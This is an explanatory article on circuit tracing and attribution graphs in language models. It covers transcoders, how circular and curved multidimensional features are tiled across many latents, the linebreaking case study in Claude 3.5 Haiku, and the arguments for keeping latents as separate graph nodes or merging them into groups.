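# Multidimensional features in attribution graphs and circuit tracing

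## How attribution graphs are built, and what a multidimensional feature is

Circuit tracing is a method for working out how a language model arrived at a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal activations and weights of neural networks as well as their behaviour. For one prompt and one predicted word, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are small pieces of the model's internal state and whose arrows show how strongly each piece raised or lowered another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out the procedure in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), building on earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues. Other groups soon reimplemented it. By the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations reviewed the results, users of the public website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

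Each internal node of an attribution graph carries a single number. That works well for a property that varies only in degree, such as "this text is about basketball". But a model can represent other properties, such as the number of characters so far on a line of text or the day of the week, along a curve in its activation space, and the method then splits each of these into many nodes. How much this matters depends on how researchers construct the graph.

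### The model underneath

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a standard transformer layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

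where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention layer has made its addition. Since layers only ever add, the vector at any depth equals the token's initial embedding plus all the contributions so far. Attribution relies on this, because one can take a sum apart and ask how much each term contributed.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer consists of several heads, and each head does two separable jobs. Its query and key matrices determine how much weight a token gives to each earlier token (the QK circuit), and its value and output matrices determine what the head copies from those tokens (the OV circuit). The softmax, which computes the weights, is nonlinear, but once the weights are known, the copying step is linear. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such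 as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The units in the middle step are called neurons.

Neurons make poor nodes for a graph because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A network with $n$ dimensions can store more than $n$ concepts if it gives each one a direction and lets the directions overlap a little, which does limited harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five directions in a plane that form a regular pentagon. No two are at right angles, so each interferes slightly with the others, but the plane holds five concepts instead of the two it could hold without overlap.

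A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary network that researchers train to undo this packing. It re-expresses an activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. One unit of a trained dictionary, with its one activation number, is a latent; Anthropic's papers call it a "feature". Sparse autoencoders reconstruct the same activations that they take as input. Transcoders take an MLP's input and predict its output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the plain version:

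$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ is the pattern that one latent responds to, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the output. Training drives most entries of $z$ to zero on any given input. The latents that remain active can be quite abstract. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, Hanna and Ameisen found latents for "accountant" already active at the end of "Someone who handles financial records is", before the model outputs "a" or "an".

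### From transcoder to replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents also contribute to later layers. For layer $\ell$, with residual stream $x^\ell$, the latents' activations $a^\ell$ and the estimate $\hat y^\ell$ of the MLP's output are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

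JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Each latent has one encoder, at its own layer, and a separate decoder for that layer and each later layer.

Cross-layer transcoders are used because models often strengthen the same signal over many layers, and per-layer transcoders then need a new latent at every step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents at layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to follow, but it may hide step-by-step amplification that really happens in the original model.

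Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output, $i$ runs over the latents of a layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ set the strength and shape of the penalty. The largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, it had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token. Neither term of the loss rewards the dictionary for preserving the shape of the activations, for example by giving neighbouring values of a quantity the same latents.

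The replacement model swaps every MLP for its reconstruction and keeps the original attention layers. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded tokens the original predicted easily. That agreement is reasonable for such a large change but too low for explaining individual predictions, and errors compound from layer to layer.

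Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back, as a constant, the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder missed. They also freeze the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation steps (which rescale the vectors between layers) at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. The local model then reproduces every activation and output of the original exactly. Because it is built to match, this agreement is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Testing that requires disturbing both models and comparing the results.

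### Nodes, edges and sums

The attribution graph describes the local replacement model on the one prompt it was built for. It has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the input tokens, the active latents (each at a particular layer and token position), the error terms, and the output logits, which are the model's raw scores for candidate next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the replacement model accounts for them.

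An edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight, the strength of the connection before activations come into it. The virtual weight measures how well the direction that $s$ adds to the residual stream matches the pattern to which $t$ responds. In full,

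$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The sum runs over the layers to which $s$ contributes before $t$ takes its input. The matrix $J$ maps a vector from the source's layer and token to the target's, with all nonlinear components held constant. It is the sum over all paths between them. Each step in a path either leaves the vector unchanged or passes it through an attention head's OV circuit, scaled by the frozen attention weight. With per-layer transcoders, the expression reduces to the product of one decoder, $J$ and one encoder, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

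If the source and target features are at the same token and the signal stays in the residual stream, the virtual weight is the inner product of the target's encoder with the sum of the source's decoders. This weight is the same on every prompt, but the contribution that passes through attention heads varies because attention weights depend on the prompt.

What makes these edges more than a heuristic is that they add up. The quantity that enters a latent's threshold, its preactivation, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

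$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

This would ordinarily fail because three parts of a transformer are nonlinear: the MLPs, the softmax in attention, and normalisation. The transcoder replaces the MLPs, and the other two are frozen, so the only nonlinearities left are the latents' own thresholds. For example, if a latent has a threshold of 1 and incoming edges of 1.5, 0.8 and −0.6, its preactivation is 1.7. This is above the threshold, so its activation is also 1.7, of which the first source supplied exactly 1.5. Doubling that source would raise the total to 3.2. This arithmetic holds only while the same latents stay active. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to diffusion models, states this condition explicitly. A larger intervention can push another latent above or below its threshold, and the graph does not represent that change.

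In one worked example, the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The finished graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through latents that promote words with the right letter in the right place, then through latents that promote "DAG", and on to the output. Three latents are active on the word "Digital", and the researchers merged such near-duplicates by hand into supernodes, sets of nodes that they treat as one.

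Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what flows along the OV circuits but not why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, in which a head finds that token because "Aunt" came before it.

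Even with sparse latents, the full graph is far too large to inspect, so a pruning step follows. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now denotes the resulting matrix, direct influence is $A$, influence over two steps is $A^2$, and so on, which gives the total

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

A node's importance is its total influence on the output logits, weighted by the probability of each. The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way. Typically a tenth of the nodes remain. The algorithm ranks each latent separately, so when several latents share a variable, its influence is divided among them, and some can be pruned while others stay.

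### When a feature has more than one dimension

Much of this machinery grew out of the linear representation hypothesis, whose older form claimed that each concept a model represents corresponds to a single direction and that an activation vector is a sparse sum of such directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) disputed the first claim but kept the second.

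Any two directions span a plane, so finding points arranged in two dimensions doesn't show that they form a single feature. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a vector of $d$ numbers to each input on which it is active. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits those numbers into two groups, $a$ and $b$, in either of two ways. In the first, the groups are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$; their example is latitude and longitude. In the second, the feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions, as when each breed of dog has its own axis and a text mentions one breed at a time. A multidimensional feature in the strict sense is one that no rotation and shift can split in either way.

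A circle passes this test. Let the position on it be $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with all angles equally likely. Knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes does not make them so. The circle is not a mixture either, because no straight line contains a sizeable share of the points. The strict conditions are too brittle for real data. Seven exact points on a circle would count as a mixture, since a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues therefore use two graded measures, the least mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations and the largest share of points that some projection puts close to zero.

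With this they revise the superposition hypothesis. Activation vectors become sums of the form

$$x(t) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(t)$$

where each $f_i$ is an irreducible feature of one or a few dimensions, and each $V_i$ is a matrix that places it in a subspace almost at right angles to the others.

To find examples of multidimensional features, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their decoder directions. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months and years each formed a circle in calendar order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 on the irreducibility measures. Most of the other high-ranking groups had no clear interpretation, and the researchers say they do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

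A model can have a circle in its activations without using it. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" correctly. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, so Engels and colleagues could test in these models whether the circle affects the answer. They moved the point on the circle to another day's position and replaced the rest of that token's activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire layer from a prompt about the other day. The plane containing the circle is therefore the natural unit for this task, and no single direction in it would suffice.

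Two months after the paper's first version, Chris Olah of Anthropic replied in a *Circuits Updates* note (2024) titled "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?". He wrote that his team's earlier definition had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Only the second seemed essential to him. Linear behavior consists of two properties: features combine by addition, and scaling a feature's vector up or down corresponds to changing its intensity. A circle can have both properties. Each point on it defines a ray from the origin, distance along the ray is intensity, and a change of angle is a change of meaning. On this view, a multidimensional feature resembles an infinite, continuous family of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the same point algebraically in *The Linear Representation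 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A one-dimensional feature is a line through the origin, and a $k$-dimensional feature is a $k$-dimensional subspace. An invertible linear map preserves both kinds of object, so linearity gives no reason to require that features be one-dimensional.

Olah also asked what separates a multidimensional feature from a set of one-dimensional ones that happen to occur together, and suggested continuity as a sign. If "midnight on Tuesday" were represented between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a multidimensional feature. Engels and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

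The later paper *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) undercuts this for the weekdays. It reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Moving the weekday steadily around the circle in an early layer made the output change slowly near each of the seven days and quickly in between.

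The weekdays, the standard example, form a circle that some models compute with, but the stretches between the days seem to be empty, and the seven days behave like seven separate states. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, and they did not test continuous ones such as colour. A quantity with many closely spaced values is a better case for studying how a dictionary breaks up a curve.

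### The curve and the space that holds it

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in its study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. Averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150 gives 150 points that trace a twisting curve.

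The curve is a feature manifold, the set of positions a representation passes through as the variable it represents changes. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is one for the character count. The subspace containing the curve can have more dimensions. Here, six directions capture 95% of the variation among the 150 average vectors. Similarly, a circle has intrinsic dimension one but needs a two-dimensional plane. (Intensity adds a coordinate in both cases, which is why Engels and colleagues describe their weekday structure as closer to a cone than a circle.) "Multidimensional" refers to the subspace, so a feature can be multidimensional even when the variable behind it is a single number.

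In practice, a count stored along a curve is easy to confuse with one stored along a line. A linear probe, which fits a single direction along which the count increases, predicts the count in Haiku with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The fit is this good because the curve advances steadily in one direction, even though it bends in others. Gurnee and colleagues explain the bending as a compromise. A separate dimension for every count would take up far too much space, and a single line would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions keeps them distinct without taking up much space.

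Their dictionary represents this curve with ten latents instead of a single one. Each latent is active over a limited range of counts, and the ranges overlap. On one prompt, one latent covered roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. For most counts, about two latents are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Covering a manifold with latents that have limited, overlapping ranges is called tiling.

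### Eight latents on a circle

A small calculation shows what tiling does to an attribution graph. Let a model represent some variable as an angle on a circle of radius 1, and let a dictionary cover the circle with eight latents whose decoder directions point to 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°. Name each after its angle, from L0 to L315. Each is active within 45 degrees of its own direction, so any angle between two neighbouring directions activates exactly those two latents. At a distance $\varphi$ past the lower one, the activations that reconstruct the point exactly are

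$$a_{lower} = \frac{\sin(45^\circ - \varphi)}{\sin 45^\circ}, \qquad a_{upper} = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin 45^\circ}$$

A real encoder, which applies one threshold to one linear combination, can only approximate these values. In this example, a target latent in a later layer responds to the vertical coordinate, $\sin\theta$. Its virtual weight from each of the eight latents is the vertical coordinate of that latent's direction: 0 for L0, 0.71 for L45, 1 for L90, and so on to −0.71 for L315.

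| Angle | Active latents | Edges into the target | Target's preactivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | L0 (0.81), L45 (0.25) | 0 and 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 30° | L0 (0.37), L45 (0.71) | 0 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60° | L45 (0.71), L90 (0.37) | 0.50 and 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 210° | L180 (0.37), L225 (0.71) | 0 and −0.50 | −0.50 |

Every row is correct, and the last column is always the sine of the angle, but the graphs look like different mechanisms. At 30° the latent L45 excites the target, while at 210° the target is inhibited by L225, a latent that does not appear in the 30° graph. Neither graph shows that L45 and L225 are positions of the same variable, or that one rule, "take the vertical coordinate", fixes all eight virtual weights. Pruning can add further distortion. At 10° the weaker latent might fall below the pruning threshold in a graph where other paths matter more, and the remaining node would represent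 0°.

Activations cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three latents to cover a full circle in a plane. Four latents at right angles can cover it with at most two active at a time, as can eight, but the summed activation rises to 1.41 halfway between two directions with four latents and never exceeds 1.08 with eight. A penalty that grows with total activation therefore favours a finer tiling, up to the point where the extra latents would be more useful for other concepts. Engels and colleagues similarly argue that the sparsity penalty works against a two-latent solution and leads the dictionary to learn many latents in the same plane, which is why grouping latents by direction could recover their circles.

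Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in this way, because the training objective preserves information but has no term for geometry. Their example is addition. Other researchers report that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show latents that act as entries in a lookup table, one for each kind of input pair. Lindsey and colleagues also note that a graph covers only one prompt, so it is more like a record of a single run of a program than the program itself. In the circle example, the two problems make each other worse, because the common rule is visible only across many angles and each graph contains only one.

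Researchers can deal with this in four broad ways. They can keep every latent as its own node, which leaves extra nodes in the graph but requires no advance guess about which variables matter. They can merge the latents that tile one manifold into a group node, so that the circle above becomes a single node whose state is an angle. They can describe the computation directly as transformations of manifolds, such as rotating one curve until it lines up with another. Or they can train replacement models whose units have several dimensions, so that the dictionary no longer has to break the curve into pieces.

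## The case for keeping each latent as its own node

The simplest of these options is to leave the graph as it is. If two latents respond to a character count of 42, the graph has two nodes, and the reader works out that they belong together. Nobody has to name variables before training a dictionary, so the latents can represent variables that no researcher thought of. A person can check a single latent by looking at its edges and the texts that activate it, without understanding the rest of the dictionary. A graph of single latents can also be accurate when the model stores a variable on a curve, because each graph covers one prompt, and on one prompt the count at a given token has just one value. That value is a single point on the curve, and two or three activations are enough to locate it. The curve appears only when someone compares many prompts.

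The linebreaking study by Gurnee and colleagues is useful for examining this view because they describe how they moved from single latents to a geometric account.

### The "aluminum" prompt

Source code, emails, scanned articles and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict a newline wherever the next word would not fit. This is difficult because the model receives token numbers, which don't include each token's length in characters, and has to infer the line width from the earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

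Their main example is a three-line prompt with an implied limit of 50 characters per line. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters. The third reads "element with atomic number 13, also called" and has 42 so far. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the correct continuation is a newline, to which Haiku gives a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46, so no newline is needed. The line lengths in the two prompts are the same, so the correct continuation depends only on the element.

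The attribution graph for the newline starts with latents for the lengths of individual tokens. These feed two sets of count latents. One set, on the last words of the prompt, represents the position in the current line. The other, on the earlier newline tokens, represents the width of the line that just ended. About a third of the way through the model, the two counts together activate boundary-detecting latents, which respond to the number of characters left before the limit, regardless of the next word. A "say aluminum" latent represents the planned word.

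These paths meet in a late latent that is active when the next word would overrun the line. It has more influence on the output than any other latent in the graph, and its two largest inputs are the "say aluminum" latent and a boundary detector. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". The model also has latents that are active when the next word only just fits, and these suppress the newline.

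This is already quite a good explanation. It identifies the intermediate quantities and their order, and shows where knowledge about chemistry enters the character arithmetic. A reader can follow all of it without knowing that any of the counts lies on a curve.

### Latents of the residual stream

The latents in this graph come from a crosscoder with 10 million latents, whereas Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the crosscoder's design, which it calls "weakly causal". The encoders and decoders are arranged as in a cross-layer transcoder, but the decoders reconstruct the residual stream instead of predicting the MLP outputs. A cross-layer transcoder's latents therefore represent what the MLPs add, while the crosscoder's represent whatever is in the residual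 stream, including what attention heads have added. This suits linebreaking, where attention heads do most of the counting.

Like a cross-layer transcoder, a crosscoder avoids repeating a latent at every layer. In a hypothetical example from the same note, a model combines two features into a third and carries all three forward. Describing this would take 13 latents with a separate dictionary for each layer, but three with an ideal crosscoder.

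Graphs of this kind need a different method for computing edges, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They compute edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge is the sum of a part that passes through attention heads, a part that passes through the MLP, and a part that simply stays in the residual stream. The attention part is

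$$\sum_{h} a_s\,a_t\,\left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\right)\,\alpha_h(p_s,p_t)$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target latents, $v_s$ and $v_t$ their decoder directions, $O_hV_h$ the OV circuit of head $h$, and $\alpha_h$ the attention that the target's token pays to the source's token. Each term belongs to one head, so the graph can show which heads carry an edge.

The method also explains why a head attended where it did. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of two residual streams with a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$ between them. Writing each stream as a sum of latents splits the score into contributions from pairs of latents:

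$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k \;\approx\; \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\;\, v_i^\top W_{QK}\,u_j$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activations and decoder directions on the attending token, and $b_j$ and $u_j$ are those on the token it attends to. (The full expansion also has bias and error terms.) The expansion supplies the step missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph. The relevant heads attend to names, particularly the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from "Sally" in only those heads' QK circuits, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

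The tradeoff is that the incoming edges no longer add up exactly to a latent's preactivation, because the signal passes through the model's original MLPs, which are nonlinear. Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt in question. So the claim that Gurnee and colleagues' graph is a true description relies more on follow-up interventions than the same claim about a transcoder graph would.

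### Ten latents for one count

The two overlapping latents mentioned earlier, for roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, are the ones active on the final word, "called". The ranges are approximate, so the second latent is active even though "called" ends at character 42. To find the rest of the family, Gurnee and colleagues computed every latent's average activation at each character count and looked for smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count. Ten latents fit.

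The latents' ranges widen as the count grows, so a latent for the start of the line covers only a few values and one for the end of a long line covers many. Animals' sense of number similarly becomes coarser as numbers get larger. The researchers also compare the latents to place cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that are active when the animal is in a particular location.

Each of the ten latents covers a wide range of counts, but the relative strengths of neighbouring latents give a finer estimate, which the task needs because one character can decide the answer. The researchers rebuilt the residual stream from the ten latents alone and averaged the result for each of the 150 counts. The rebuilt curve stayed close to the real one, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions, like a smooth curve approximated by short segments. The model's own estimate is also imprecise at this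 stage. Classifiers trained to read the count after layer 1 had a typical error of five characters, so at least part of the width of the latents' ranges reflects the model and not the dictionary.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar latents in public dictionaries for two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The 20 latents that varied most with position had peaks spread over almost the whole line, and the space spanned by the selected latents contained nearly all of the position curve. GPT-2, which is poor at predicting line breaks, gave a weaker match. However, all the lines were wrapped at 150 characters, so a latent for "62 characters so far" would have looked the same as one for "88 characters left", which limits what the reproduction shows about single-latent nodes.

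Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report a more surprising result about where such latents come from. They looked for position latents in a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, using *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped at widths from 30 to 80. Of the eight cleanest latents at layer 20, seven had a profile that followed that of one particular MLP neuron. I think this is evidence both for and against keeping each latent as its own node.

 

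If a latent matches a neuron in the model, it is unlikely to be an arbitrary slice of the curve, which supports giving it a node. But a graph could then use the neuron directly instead of the dictionary. The result may not carry over to Haiku, where the count forms in the first two layers, mainly through attention. In Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, the clear spiral of positions appears only around layer 18.

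Latents do not always form an orderly family, even for a variable with a natural order. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models. For the nesting depth of brackets, they found latents with clear preferences, such as one for depth zero and one that peaked at the greatest depth. For the order of magnitude of numbers, up to 12 of the top 20 latents had a strong peak, but the profiles were erratic and none rose or fell steadily. The erratic shapes are a more serious problem than the lack of steady profiles, because latents that tile a variable are supposed to rise and then fall. The average activations for the different magnitudes did not form a coherent curve either, so a geometric description would have done no better.

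### How the researchers found the variables

The strongest evidence for single latents is that Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried to do without them. They trained probes for quantities they thought the model might track and patched activations from one prompt into another, partly to test whether latents were useful at all.

In hindsight, they give three reasons. They did not know to separate the line width from the current count, and some of their probes targeted a mixture of the two. They did not expect the model to represent the line width only on newline tokens, so they looked in the wrong places. And they started with probes that fit a single direction, which suits a straight line better than a curve.

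The first attribution graph had several edges from latents on the previous newline to latents that predict a newline. Breaking the attention scores down by pairs of latents showed what the heads were comparing. The leading latent on the newline's side meant "the previous line was 40–60 characters long", and the leading latent on the current token meant "the current character count is 35–50". The graph therefore showed researchers both variables and where to find them. The geometric account also began with single latents, because the researchers first suspected a curve when they noticed that several count latents were usually active at once with different strengths.

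This is one team's account of one project, with no comparison group, and a different team might have guessed the right probes. But it fits a broader pattern. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse dictionaries are strong tools for discovering concepts that researchers cannot already name, but weak tools for acting on those they can. They review an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers answered 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers that used latents did no better than those that used the model's own activations, which is expected because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations.

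Nobody knew which counts to look for in linebreaking until the attribution graph was built. T-Tech, working afterwards, could begin with linear probes and turn to latents last. The case for single-latent nodes is therefore strongest at the start of an investigation.

### One computation, two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues go further and claim a duality between latents and geometry. They say that the activations of the ten latents describe the count completely, apart from reconstruction error, and that a position on the curve does too. They say that what attention heads do with the count can likewise be described in terms of either latents or geometry.

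The formula for attention scores shows why. Let $a_i(c)$ be the activation of count latent $i$ when the current count is $c$, and $b_j(k)$ the activation of width latent $j$ when the line width is $k$. The score with which a head attends from the current token to the newline is then approximately

$$S(c,k) \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i(c)\,b_j(k)\,M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = v_i^\top W_{QK}\,u_j$$

$M$ is a fixed table of virtual weights through the head, with a row for each count latent and a column for each width latent. Together with the activation profiles, it gives the head's score for every combination of count and width. In the geometric description, the same matrix $W_{QK}$ rotates one curve until it lines up with the other. The two descriptions are equivalent because they express the same product. On the "aluminum" prompt, only a few latents are active, so only a few entries of the table matter.

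The two descriptions can still differ in how easy they are to understand. Gurnee and colleagues think the geometric one is simpler here, and they call the needless complication of the other a "complexity tax". They are more cautious about whether the duality holds in general, saying only that the geometric structures models learn will "likely" allow both descriptions.

In practice, it is much easier to go from latents to geometry than to start with geometry. The researchers drew the curve by averaging the activations at each count, which requires a label for every token. A short program can supply that label for character counts, but not for "the word the model is about to say" or "the answer this passage treats as correct", where it isn't clear what the axis would be. Even in the linebreaking study, the researchers relied entirely on latents for the more semantic steps. Using single latents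 as nodes lets one graph connect a count to "say aluminum", even though only the count has a known curve.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same crosscoder, examined a head in Haiku that helps answer multiple-choice questions. The researchers projected the head's activations onto the directions of greatest variation and saw one continuous cloud with no visible structure. The latents were more informative. On multiple-choice prompts, the head matched a latent for "about to give an answer" with one for "correct answer". The head's key weights also brought "correct answer" close to other latents that mark content as relevant, although these latents are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function, finding content the text is about to repeat, but they had checked only a handful of examples.

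The same study also gives a reason not to read too much into such examples, since attributions can be correct on several prompts without revealing the rule a head follows. One of the heads that compute line width also links the two halves of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. The simple projection separated this head's three jobs well. For the years, the latents on individual prompts suggested that the head handles everything from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

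### Latents that looked alike

The linebreaking study also weakens the claim that people can inspect each latent alone. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. When Gurnee and colleagues did this, they found dozens of latents that all seemed to be vaguely about newlines and wrapped text. They could tell them apart only after they plotted their activations against the character count on synthetic text with known line widths. One family represented how many characters were left over when the previous line ended. This is useful to the model because the first word of the new line must have been too long to fit in that gap.

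Automatic labelling has the same weakness. T-Tech compared its position latents with the machine-written descriptions on Neuronpedia and found that the descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the latents' role in tracking position.

This objection is weaker against single-latent nodes than it first seems. One way of inspecting the latents failed, but the synthetic text resolved the confusion one latent at a time, without anyone having to merge the latents or fit a curve first. However, making the synthetic text requires some idea of which variable to vary, and that weakens the claim that latents reveal variables nobody thought of. In this case the idea came from the graph, where the latents' connections to newline tokens and newline predictions narrowed down what they could represent.

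Gurnee and colleagues suspected that AI agents could speed up this work, and such agents now exist. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one that writes and runs code to refine and rank hypotheses about latents in Gemma 2 2B. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes another that inserts words from the model's vocabulary into short templates to see what activates a latent, then intervenes on the latent to see which outputs change. A template such as "The" followed by one word would not expose a count latent, because the distance from the last newline would barely vary. But this agent can also change the surrounding text, so it could in principle build wrapped lines of different widths, as Gurnee and colleagues did by hand.

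## The case for merging groups of latents into single nodes

A graph can contain many more nodes than its explanation has steps, even when every latent has an accurate label. In the acronym example from Ameisen and colleagues, the three latents for "Digital" respond to the word in different contexts and capitalisations, but the acronym depends only on the word starting with D. All three also have positive edges to the same later nodes, so a reader can treat them as one node without losing anything that matters for predicting "DAG".

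Merging latents also helps with experiments. The supernode for "say D_" in the same graph contains six latents. If researchers suppress only one of them, the other five can still carry the signal, and the effect may be too small to notice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore intervene on whole supernodes. They usually reverse the sign of every member's activation and measure the total activation of each later supernode. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected the "say DA_" supernode, as expected from the graph.

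### Duplicates and tiles

Similar latents can have several causes, and the right way to merge them depends on the cause. One common cause is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a general concept into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" latent would be. They found none, and the latents became less general as the dictionary grew.

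Tiling also produces groups of similar latents, but unlike duplicates, these latents are not interchangeable. On the acronym prompt, it doesn't matter which of the three "Digital" latents supplies the signal. With two character-count latents, the relative strengths show whether the line has 40 characters or 50. A merged node for duplicates therefore needs only a strength, while one for a tiled curve must also record a position on the curve.

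The potential benefit is larger for tiled curves. Different count latents are active at different line lengths in linebreaking prompts, so two graphs of the same mechanism may have few nodes in common. Ameisen and colleagues describe a general version of this problem with their supernodes, where different members of a category can be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises. A single node for the whole family of count latents would appear in both graphs, with a different position on the curve in each.

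### Grouping by hand

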